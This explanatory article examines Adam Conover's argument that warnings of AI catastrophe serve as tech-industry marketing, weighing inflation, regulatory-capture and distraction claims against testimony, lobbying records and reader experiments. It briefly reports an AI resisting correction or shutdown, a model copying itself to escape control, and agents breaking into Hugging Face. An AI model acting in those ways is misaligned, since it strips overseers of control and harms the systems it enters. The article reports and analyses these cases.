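# Adam Conover's claim that warnings of AI catastrophe are tech-industry marketing

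## Who Adam Conover is and which AI warnings he objects to

Adam Conover is an American comedian, writer and podcast host. Since 2023 he has argued that warnings that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity serve as marketing for the companies that build it. He says the warnings make AI products seem more powerful than they are, encourage rules that favor the largest firms, and draw attention away from the people AI already harms. He did not originate the argument, and academics and technology journalists were making parts of it around the same time. Conover is not a computer scientist. He came to the subject as a professional debunker and as a union negotiator in a Hollywood strike partly over AI.

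### Career and union work

Conover became known for *Adam Ruins Everything*, a comedy series that ran on the American cable channel truTV from 2015 to 2019. In a typical episode, an ordinary person repeats a common belief, and Conover turns up uninvited to explain why it is wrong, using sketches, expert interviews and citations shown briefly on screen. The other character is miserable by the end of the third act, and in the fourth Conover offers a useful way to apply the new knowledge. A whole episode covered the show's own mistakes.

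The series grew out of Conover's stand-up routine about diamonds, which he based on a 1982 article in *The Atlantic* about how De Beers used advertising to give diamonds their place in the culture. In his later argument about AI, he again takes something his audience believes and points to the company that profits from the belief. This is a good way to find beliefs worth checking, but a company can profit from a belief whether or not it is true. De Beers profits from the belief that diamonds are romantic, which its advertising made true, and also from the belief that they are hard, which is true regardless of advertising.

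Since 2019 Conover has hosted *Factually!*, a podcast on which he interviews researchers and authors, and in 2022 he made *The G Word*, a Netflix series about the federal government. Much of what he has said about AI is on the podcast, but his guests' opinions are not his, and the unsigned show notes under an episode may not reflect his views either.

His union is the Writers Guild of America West, which represents film and television writers. Members first elected him to its board in 2021, when he took the last of eight two-year seats with 1,379 votes (Writers Guild of America West, *WGAW Announces 2021 Officers and Board of Directors Election Results*, 2021). He was re-elected in 2023 (Writers Guild of America West, 2023), and in September 2025 he came fifth of seventeen candidates (Writers Guild of America West, 2025). He also sat on the committee that negotiated the 2023 contract with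 the studios (Writers Guild of America West, *WGA Announces 2023 MBA Negotiating Committee*). He is not on the committee for the 2026 round.

AI does not seem to have been why Conover joined the Writers Guild of America's negotiating committee. In the guild's *Meet the Negotiating Committee*, he said he joined because of the problems of comedy and variety writers and an interest in how organizing "can propel social change", and he described the main issues as pay and working conditions. But AI was a factor in the strike, according to the guild's magazine, Written By, which says writers watched the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 with "grim anticipation". On 18 April 2023, the day after members voted by 97.85 percent to authorize the strike, Conover explained the dispute on WNYC, New York public radio. The summary of that segment, *Adam Conover Explains How Streaming Impacts TV Writers* (2023),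 lists AI in the writers' room among the causes. By July, he was explaining why he did not fear being replaced by AI anytime soon, according to the show notes of Crooked Media's *The Strike to Keep Hollywood Human, with Adam Conover* (2023).

As an elected officer of a writers' union, Conover has reason to want the public to think about writers' jobs. The head of an AI company may likewise have reason to want the public to think about the power of AI, but having an interest doesn't make either person wrong.

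### Why some researchers fear losing control of AI

Conover objects to warnings that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's future. People who think such a catastrophe is likely are often called doomers, an informal and usually dismissive word. Their argument does not assume that the AI would hate anyone.

The argument starts from how engineers make large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They set up a network with many adjustable values, feed it large amounts of text, and let an automatic procedure adjust the values until the network predicts well what comes next. Further training rewards the answers that people prefer. Nobody writes the model's behavior line by line. The outline of Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with the AI-risk campaigner Nate Soares,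 describes this as the difference between things "grown" and things "crafted". A grown system can pick up drives that nobody chose. The usual comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left descendants, but it produced humans who like sex and sugar and have since invented contraception and sweeteners.

Almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that stays switched on and has money, computing power and freedom to act. According to this argument, an AI system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction, even if the goal were harmless in itself. The people in charge can retrain it or turn it off while it is weaker than they are. The worry is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task, which might arrive quickly if AI systems took over designing their successors. Its position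 relative to humans would then be roughly like that of humans relative to other animals.

Each step of the argument has critics. The computer scientist Cal Newport challenges the assumption that superintelligence is coming. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he writes that a speaker who lectured a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus would first have to explain why anyone could clone one. He thinks some AI safety circles skip that part. Not everyone who accepts the argument thinks disaster is likely. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent and expected things to go "really, really great" otherwise.

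### The two public warnings of 2023

Two documents brought this worry from specialist circles into the news. The earlier one, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. It called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to one. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

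Loss of control is only one of the letter's concerns. Its last question, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", follows three others, including one about propaganda and one about automating jobs. The first work in its footnotes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and three colleagues about the risks of ever-larger language models. The citation did not persuade them to support the letter, and Bender's list of publications at the University of Washington includes a joint statement in reply to it, dated 31 March.

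More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Kahn (2023) reported on it for *Fortune* on 29 March, and the Future of Life Institute's page later gave a total of 31,810. Prominent signers included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and Gary Marcus, a critic of large language models who has been a guest on Conover's podcast. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, also signed. The list of prominent names does not include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind or Amodei, but it does include three DeepMind research scientists.

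Those three lab leaders, who head the companies that build the most capable models, did sign the second document, a single sentence of twenty-two words released on 30 May 2023. Its signers hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Altman, Hassabis and Amodei beside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who had left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers. Executives of Microsoft and Google signed, but leaders of Meta did not. The list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes people with no AI to sell, such as the climate writer Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe.

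Unlike the letter, which asked companies to give something up, the statement deliberately made no specific request. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told *The New York Times* that a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message", as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). Anyone inclined to Conover's view would find it telling that the lab leaders signed the warning that required nothing of them. But people who believed in the danger and thought a six-month halt unworkable could have made the same choice, so it is weak evidence on its own. Signing the more demanding letter doesn't prove that someone's motives were pure, either. Soon after the letter appeared, Musk was reportedly backing a ChatGPT competitor of his own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023).

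### Three claims that can come apart

Conover's view combines three claims. The inflation claim is that warnings of catastrophe make AI products look more powerful than they are. The capture claim is that the warnings invite regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry end up benefiting its leading firms. The distraction claim is that the warnings draw attention away from present harms: lost work, the use of copyrighted material without permission, biased decisions, and scams.

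In the spring of 2023, other people were each making one of these claims. Brian Merchant made the inflation claim in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), in the week of the pause letter. For a man in Altman's position, he wrote, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy." On the day of the extinction statement, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suggested something close to the capture claim. He pointed to the Center for AI Safety's opaque funding and wondered whether the campaign was linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times added that Facebook had earlier asked for rules and then had a say when lawmakers wrote them. Bender made the distraction claim in a tweet that Columbia Journalism Review quotes, in which "AI bros" shout "Look a monster!" so that nobody notices their data theft and energy use.

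Conover's own words directly support two of the three. Harrison Dupré reports in *Video Brutally Takes Down the AI Hype Wave* that Conover's 2023 video "A.I. is B.S." accused companies of using "AI" as a marketing term to hype weak products, and called the fear of a robot takeover a fantasy "designed to distract you". The closest support for capture is in the unsigned show notes for Headgum's *The ACTUAL Danger of A.I. with Gary Marcus*, which criticize tech companies for favoring self-regulation of long-term risks while overlooking misinformation, bias and scams. That complaint is related but different, because a company that wants to police itself is trying to avoid the state's rules, whereas capture means getting the state to write rules the company likes.

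Inflation, capture and distraction can each occur without the others. If frightening talk impresses investors but Congress passes nothing, or passes a law that costs the big labs more than anyone else, there is inflation without capture. Or customers may avoid a product whose maker calls it dangerous, while the same maker still ends up with a licensing scheme that only rich companies can afford. If newspapers have limited space for AI and fill it with extinction, workers and artists lose coverage even when the talk sells nothing and changes no law. Distraction can also fail when the other two succeed, if alarm about extinction draws reporters and legislators to AI and they then take an interest in the copyright suits.

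Each claim is also ambiguous between effect and intention. Sales figures or statutes could bear out the claim that "this talk helps AI companies." Showing that the talk is "designed to distract you" requires evidence of what people at the companies believed and meant, because even a sincere warning can be excellent publicity.

None of the three, on either reading, settles whether advanced AI is dangerous. An insurer gains when people talk about floods, but that doesn't affect whether a flood comes. People can also doubt the danger without believing in a marketing plot. Newport traces talk of superintelligence to subcultures that formed around the tech world in the early 2000s, long before there were chatbots to sell, and he thinks the believers are simply mistaken. Motive does matter to a listener who cannot check the argument and must rely on the speaker's word. Such a listener has reason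 to discount Altman's alarm, and rather less reason to discount Hinton's.

### The June 2022 episode with Emily Bender

The earliest trace of Conover's view predates both warnings and ChatGPT. On 21 June 2022, *Factually!* released an episode with Bender as the guest. A week earlier, just after a Google engineer had declared the company's chatbot sentient, she had published an article in *The Guardian* on how human-like programs play on people's empathy, including that of Google engineers. According to the show notes, Earwolf's *The Real Problem with A.I. with Emily Bender* (2022), the episode is about resisting "the urge to be impressed" by big tech's AI promises, and believing in the "fantasy" of AI may turn out "worse than the reality."

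This account relies only on the notes, so the wording may be Conover's, Bender's or a producer's. The notes already contain the basis of the inflation claim, that the public credits AI with more than it can do and that this mistake does harm. The criticism in 2022 was of companies' promises, and there is no mention of extinction or regulation.

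## The 2023 video "A.I. is B.S." and whether danger sells AI products

Conover's 2022 episode with Bender was about exaggerated promises. In the spring of 2023, he extended the complaint to superintelligence in a 25-minute YouTube video called "A.I. is B.S." He wasn't responding to the lab leaders' extinction statement, which came out later, on 30 May. He mainly criticized what companies said their products could do.

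### The argument of the video

Conover begins by saying that artificial intelligence is a real field of computer science that has made major progress. He objects to "the marketing term AI", which he says companies attach to "barely functional products" to raise their share prices. Harrison Dupré quotes him as saying that tech companies are "powered by hype" and that profit alone isn't enough for them. He argues that they must also persuade investors that they own a technology that will let them dominate an industry. The buyer he has in mind is therefore often a shareholder, who pays for a product's potential.

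Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term was promotional from the start. She traces it to a funding proposal by John McCarthy and three colleagues for a 1956 summer project. They needed a label that would group several unrelated problems, appeal to a funder and distinguish their work from the neighboring field of cybernetics. She argues that the label still helps sell products because it suggests that one technology folds proteins, plays chess and writes essays. This supports Conover's case, since a company with a poor chatbot can benefit from the reputation of someone else's protein research.

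Conover accuses Tesla, which sells a driver-assistance system called Autopilot, of lying about AI in its videos, according to GeekTyrant's *Adam Conover Talks About Problems with A.I. in New Video*. He criticizes Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, because a program that imitates text is no substitute for a tool that finds sources. He considers ChatGPT glorified autocorrect. He also describes ethicists at Google and Microsoft who lost their jobs after raising problems with AI. He concedes that some uses are good, including collision detection in cars and video game characters that adapt to the player.

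He turns to the fear of a robot takeover only after this. He says the hype has made people worry that superintelligence is close, and he calls that worry a "tech bro fantasy" that hides the real risk. That risk, he says, is that companies lie about "broken tech" to push worse versions of existing things on people, "all while stealing the work of real people to do it." The fear would hide this risk because people who are afraid that a chatbot is too clever are unlikely to ask whether it works.

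In this passage, Conover says that the hype produces the fear. He doesn't say that a warning of catastrophe can itself raise a share price. Harrison Dupré comes closer to that claim when she writes, in her own voice, that buzz grows especially when the people pushing the technology suggest it could destroy the world. The examples in the video also concern boasts. A misleading car video is good evidence that a company will exaggerate what its product can do, but no evidence that anyone used fear to sell it.

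### The April 2023 episode with Bender and Gebru

In April 2023 Conover had Bender back on *Factually!* with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's ethical AI team. Both women helped write *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and Gebru lost her job at Google a few months before the paper appeared. This account of the episode relies only on Headgum's show notes, *A.I. and Stochastic Parrots with Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru*, which describe a discussion of "what everyone gets wrong about A.I." and mention the paper but not the pause letter.

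Conover's autocorrect line is a blunter form of the paper's central image. A stochastic parrot strings words together using statistical patterns in its training text, without reference to their meaning. The paper also warned about the environmental and social harm of building ever-larger models. Conover's complaint about stolen work is closer to the reply that Gebru, Bender and two co-authors made to the pause letter. They argued that the harm comes from people and companies using automated systems now, and objected to exploited labor and data taken without permission. Conover may have got his complaint from them or from his own union.

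Neither idea is itself a claim that frightening people is a sales technique, but Bender soon made that claim too. Her *Media* page lists an August 2023 interview in the Dutch newspaper *NRC* whose headline quotes her describing apocalyptic visions of AI as marketing. The parrot image makes this conclusion tempting, because if a chatbot only recombines text, an expert who says its successors might kill everyone seems to be either badly mistaken or trying to sell something.

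### How a warning could work as an advertisement

The inflation claim can be set out in four steps:

1. A technology that could end the world would have to be extremely powerful.
2. People who believe a company's warning will therefore believe that the company is building something extremely powerful.
3. Investors, recruits and customers pay for power.
4. So the warning brings in money, whatever the speaker's reason for giving it.

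Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology and the press, made the argument at length in *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published in Techdirt in April 2023. She adapted it from Joseph Bernstein's writing about Facebook. During the Cambridge Analytica scandal, critics said that targeted advertising had swung elections. Bernstein pointed out that this alarm helped Facebook sell ads, because advertisers want a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Weiss-Blatt argued that alarm about superintelligence similarly helps AI companies attract investors and future employees.

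The comparison works well for investors but poorly for customers. An advertiser who buys persuasion gets what the critics fear. But an insurance company that buys a chatbot to answer the phone doesn't need a system powerful enough to end civilization, and may well prefer a supplier who doesn't mention that danger. Investors and recruits are betting on future systems, so step 3 is more plausible for them.

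Danger is bad publicity for most products. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy paper warning that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, and regretting that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Nobody would take this for clever marketing. But unlike a truck's tendency to catch fire, an AI system's ability to break into computers makes it a better product in one sense. A warning can advertise a product when the same ability makes it both dangerous and valuable. This applies well to warnings about misuse but less well to warnings about loss of control, since a system that ignores its owner is defective as well as powerful.

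People making these arguments infer the size of the effect. Weiss-Blatt gives no figures for what investors or buyers did after hearing a warning. A direct test would show investors the same pitch with and without a paragraph about extinction and compare their offers. The closest thing to a measurement in this literature is a Reuters Institute study of British coverage of AI, cited in New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*. More than half the articles in the study were about new industry products, and 12 percent mentioned Musk. These figures show who gets press attention, but not whether fear brings in money.

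Other executives' public statements are an indirect test of the claim. If talk of extinction sold AI, the heads of the richest technology companies should be using it. The Obsolete Newsletter, a Substack on AI and capitalism, reviewed their statements in December 2024 and found that Musk was the only current head of a big technology firm who said outright that AI poses an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon, and Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of a takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out.

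This is decent evidence that the industry as a whole doesn't need fear to raise money, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Nadella and Zuckerberg run profitable companies with a lot to lose from frightened legislators, while a young company that must raise billions before it makes a profit has more to gain from looking historically important. The newsletter's author, a freelance journalist who rejects the marketing theory, wrote in reply to a comment that OpenAI had probably benefited most from hype.

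### Altman's early remarks and the release of GPT-2

Critics like to quote a remark Altman made in June 2015, while he was helping to found OpenAI. As The Obsolete Newsletter recounts, he said that AI would probably end the world but that there would be "great companies" before it did. OpenAI had nothing to sell yet. Four months earlier, when there was no OpenAI to promote, he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The 2015 remarks show that he saw both a danger and a business opportunity, but they don't show which mattered more to him.

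The release of GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, is better evidence because it concerns something the company did. In 2019 OpenAI announced the model and said it would withhold the full version for fear of misuse. It released smaller versions first and the full model some months later. The warning drew worldwide attention to a model that was weak by later standards. According to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, GPT-2 could barely get through a coherent paragraph.

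OpenAI's caution may have been sincere. The company said in 2019 that it was worried about misuse, and nobody had claimed that GPT-2 would end the world. Releasing a model in stages is a sensible way to find out whether people will abuse it, and a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never appears. The episode shows that a warning can bring publicity to a weak system, but not that OpenAI intended this.

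In April 2026, Anthropic similarly said that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities", in a statement quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Anthropic said the model was better than human experts at finding security flaws in software, and that the consequences for the economy and national security could be severe. Thomas Germain of the BBC remarked that McDonald's never announces a burger so delicious that serving it would be unethical, according to TechFeed's Japanese summary of his article. Bender told Germain that the announcement was part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

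Outsiders can't easily check a claim about a model they can't use. Axios says in the companies' defense that the labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them and may be warning about progress nobody else can observe. But the same secrecy would also make an exaggeration hard to detect.

A more specific charge concerns system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's training, failures and safety tests. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines an unsettling anecdote from the GPT-4 card that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has often retold. OpenAI's version left out the prompts and interventions of the humans running the test, so the model appeared to act more independently than it had. The article also notes that companies publish these cards voluntarily, even though they read like the side effects in a drug commercial,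 and suggests that fear may be "the best advertising money can't buy." The omission is more telling than this guess about motive, because it made the product look both scarier and more capable than a full account would have.

### Whether the products still barely work

A warning oversells a product only if the product is weaker than the warning implies. Conover's phrase "barely functional" was already too harsh for some uses in 2023. New Lines Magazine, which was skeptical of the panic, reported that the YouTuber Tom Scott asked ChatGPT for help with a coding problem and within seconds got a program that worked after he tidied it up a little.

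For software, the description is wrong by late 2026. According to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, could already write complex programs in one go. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to the models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that on METR's original chart, the length of task leading models could complete, measured in human working time, doubled every four months. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities needed for AI research were still growing fast and had become harder to measure.

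AI models have made similar gains in mathematics, and Newsroom America gives the same reason for both. A computer can check the answers, so engineers can train a model by automatically rewarding it for each correct one.

"Autocorrect" was a fair description of what engineers first train a language model to do, but it is a poor guide to what the trained model can do, because predicting the next line of a correct proof may require getting the mathematics right.

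Gebru and Bender haven't changed their minds. In September 2026, they argued in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* that the mathematical breakthroughs Anthropic and then OpenAI had announced were less original than they looked, and that the summer's hacking incidents resulted from poor security. They also object to the phrase "rogue model" because it shifts blame from a company to its product. That objection holds however capable the models are. Their point about originality supports Conover's case less, because a mathematical result can be less novel than its publicity suggests and still be beyond a "barely functional" product. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

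The models are much less impressive on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On test design, though, newer models had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

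Real work is also messier than a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam still calls the real capabilities impressive. Conover said in 2023 that the products didn't work, while Naam says that they work but are well behind the forecasts of imminent superintelligence. The inflation claim is now much more plausible about those forecasts than about the products.

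Some critics no longer base their case on AI being weak. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that hype is a problem because of its effects, whether or not it is accurate. In his account, stories that make AI seem transformative and inevitable concentrate money and power in the industry and leave the public with little say. No benchmark result could refute this argument, but it also lacks the reassurance Conover meant to offer, because a technology can enrich its makers through hype and still be as dangerous as they say.

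### Warnings from people with no product to sell

Fear of AI predates the companies that now profit from it. Bender's own history of the term mentions Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and depicts robots wiping out humanity. The modern argument developed largely on LessWrong, a web forum Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, six years before OpenAI existed.

Not everyone who shares the fear sells AI. Hinton left Google before he signed the extinction statement. The Obsolete Newsletter points out that Bengio never took a job in big tech and has become one of the most prominent people warning of extinction. Both men helped invent the methods behind today's models, so ignorance of the technology doesn't obviously explain their fear either.

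Weiss-Blatt answers that alarm can itself be a product. She writes that Altman at least uses apocalyptic talk to sell software, while campaigners such as Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology make their living from the panic. She adds that the Future of Life Institute started with $10 million from Musk, whose foundation supplied 3.5 million of its 4 million euros in 2021. This is a reasonable warning about professional campaigners and their donors, but it is a weak argument against Hinton and Bengio, who were famous long before they said anything about extinction. A critic could still say that pioneers look more important if their invention might end the world, but almost any expert who warns about anything could face a similar accusation.

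Others answer that cynics can exploit fears that other people sincerely hold. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, distinguishes engineers who frighten themselves with their own "algorithmic card tricks" from executives who market the fear. A commenter on The Obsolete Newsletter's article argued that even if most believers are honest, some people may have exploited the fear for gain, and named Altman as the most likely example. The article's author largely agreed, but guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015.

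This answer preserves the idea that companies profit from the fear, but it contradicts Conover's claim that the fear was "designed to distract you", because people with nothing to sell developed it before companies took it up. "Tech bro fantasy" is a little more accurate as a description of where the fear spread, since New Lines Magazine traces its popularity among Silicon Valley's rich partly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. But whether the fear is a fantasy depends on what AI systems can do. Bode's explanation of the frightened engineers assumes that they are being fooled by card tricks. That was easier to believe of GPT-2, which struggled to finish a paragraph, than of models that write complex programs.

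## Altman's call for regulation, and whether extinction talk hides present harms

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement came out, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. If the warnings were a way of getting favorable rules, there should be evidence of it in his testimony. The transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

### The license Altman proposed

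Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the license if necessary. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including one that checks whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit the results.

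When Senator Mazie Hirono said she couldn't picture such a licensing scheme, Altman replied that current models didn't need one. He meant it for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold should be. Altman said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred to base it on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted to spare start-ups, open-source developers and independent researchers, and said "the regulatory pressure should be on us" and on Google.

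Not everyone in the industry agreed with Altman. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, told Senator Lindsey Graham that she didn't think a new agency was necessary. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, enforced largely by existing regulators.

### How a license could keep out rivals

Tests, audits and lawyers cost a small company nearly as much as they cost a large one, but the large one can spread the expense over far more customers. A start-up may also run out of money while it waits for approval. And open-source developers can't promise a regulator that nobody will modify a model after its release.

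Established companies also know the most about the technology, so an agency may depend on them for its tests and staff. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend other people.

The venture capitalist Bill Gurley made the regulatory capture claim that September, as Fortune (2023) reported. His firm had invested in Tropos Networks, whose wireless equipment appealed to mayors who wanted free downtown wi-fi. According to Gurley, Verizon and Comcast used lobbyists to push bills through the Pennsylvania legislature that protected them from such challengers, and similar rules spread to other states. He then showed his audience a headline about Altman's Senate appearance. Gurley had a financial interest too, because venture capitalists make money by backing challengers. His telecom example is also stronger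 evidence of capture than Altman's Senate appearance, because the telecom companies got their bills and Altman had only made a proposal.

Altman's threshold would deal with part of the problem, because a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model would need no license. A start-up trying to match OpenAI's best model would still need one, and that is the rival OpenAI has most reason to fear. Such a company already has to pay for enormous amounts of computing power, though, so an audit might not add much to its costs. The barrier could be trivial or prohibitive, depending on details that Altman mostly left open.

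The senators heard this objection at the hearing itself. Asked about the risks of an agency, Gary Marcus named "regulatory capture" and described rules with "so much burden that only the big players can do it." Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that the companies' scientists would outmaneuver an agency that lacked money and expertise.

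### The July 2023 episode with Gary Marcus

Marcus was Conover's guest on *Factually!* two months later, on 12 July. This account relies on Headgum's show notes, which include a complaint about companies wanting to regulate themselves but no mention of regulatory capture and no quotation from Conover. Marcus used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the Senate, and there is no good basis for attributing it to Conover.

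The complaint about self-regulation doesn't fit what Altman had asked for. He agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its license. A company that wants to supervise itself would not normally ask for that, unless it expected to control the agency.

Marcus is also hard to cite in support of the view that the alarm was an act. He told the senators that he was sitting next to Altman and that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically". He still objected to the big companies' preferred plan, which he summed up as "Trust us", because of the money at stake and because "missions drift."

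### What the companies did when rules were on the table

None of the industry-wide protections Altman called for became law, according to Longview Investigations, which made a podcast series about the history of AI. So the license he proposed never kept competitors out of the market. The claim of regulatory capture must therefore rest on how the companies behaved when legislators proposed other rules.

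OpenAI was already seeking lighter regulation in Europe. In a 2022 paper for European officials, which Time magazine obtained and reported on in June 2023, the company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Under the draft AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a high-risk label would have imposed much heavier duties. This lobbying did not depend on frightening anyone, and a warning about extinction would, if anything, have undercut it.

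A California bill, SB 1047, offered a better test in 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans against catastrophic harm. It was close to what Altman had described to the senators, with the burden on the largest developers and small ones mostly exempt, though it did not require a license. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

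A defender of the capture claim could reply that companies want only the rules they write themselves, which may well be true. But if support for regulation counts as evidence of capture, and opposition counts as evidence that the companies were holding out for a better deal, the claim no longer predicts anything.

Altman testified before the Senate again in May 2025, telling the Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. StationLM's *The Last Invention*, a summary of the Longview series, attributes his change of position to competition. He had raised the same worry in 2023, when he told Senator Peter Welch that an agency might slow American companies and let China or someone else get ahead. He treated this then as a risk to manage while setting up a licensing agency, but by 2025 he treated it as a reason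 not to require approval at all.

Industry money has also gone into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. It started with more than $100 million and opposed strict state rules on AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, has since launched his own super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

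Unlike Conover, who says fear of AI serves the industry, Sacks says the industry's opponents fund it. Fortune (2025) reported his view that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had earlier argued that AI companies profit from the panic.

Sacks's campaign is hard to reconcile with the idea that frightened voters help AI companies. The fear may still have been useful in 2023 and become a nuisance later. Gizmodo takes roughly this view, describing executives who practically begged Congress for regulation while selling to the government and who now tell everyone to calm down. But if the companies wanted a protective license in 2023, they did not get one.

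Because the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, it can't shut competitors out of the market, but it can help a company argue that binding rules are unnecessary. The complaint in Conover's show notes about companies that prefer to regulate themselves fits this case better than the capture claim does.

Overall, this looks much more like an industry resisting binding rules than one using fear to obtain them, though Anthropic is a partial exception. Altman's approach may have won him access to lawmakers. His biographer, Keach Hagey, told Longview Investigations that he held private briefings for them before the 2023 hearing, gave out his cell phone number and helped them feel less foolish about the technology. At the hearing, she said, "they loved him." A legislator who learns about AI from the head of an AI company may also pick up his ideas about which rules are practical. That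 influence would be subtler than a license, but still valuable. However, ChatGPT's fame could have won him the same access without any talk of catastrophe.

### Testing the distraction claim on readers

Some respected institutions shared Conover's concern that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

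*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses the version of the claim in which talk of extinction produces hype and investment, which then distract from current harms. Even if hype and investment have grown, this version holds only if the talk caused the growth and the growth drew attention away from the harms. The paper suggests a simpler order of events, in which ChatGPT attracted the interest and the money, and the rush to build more AI then made people more worried about extinction.

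Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on readers in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

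The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If extinction talk distracted readers from immediate harms, their concern about those harms should have fallen. Instead, their rating of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points in the first study. The increase in the third study was smaller and not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

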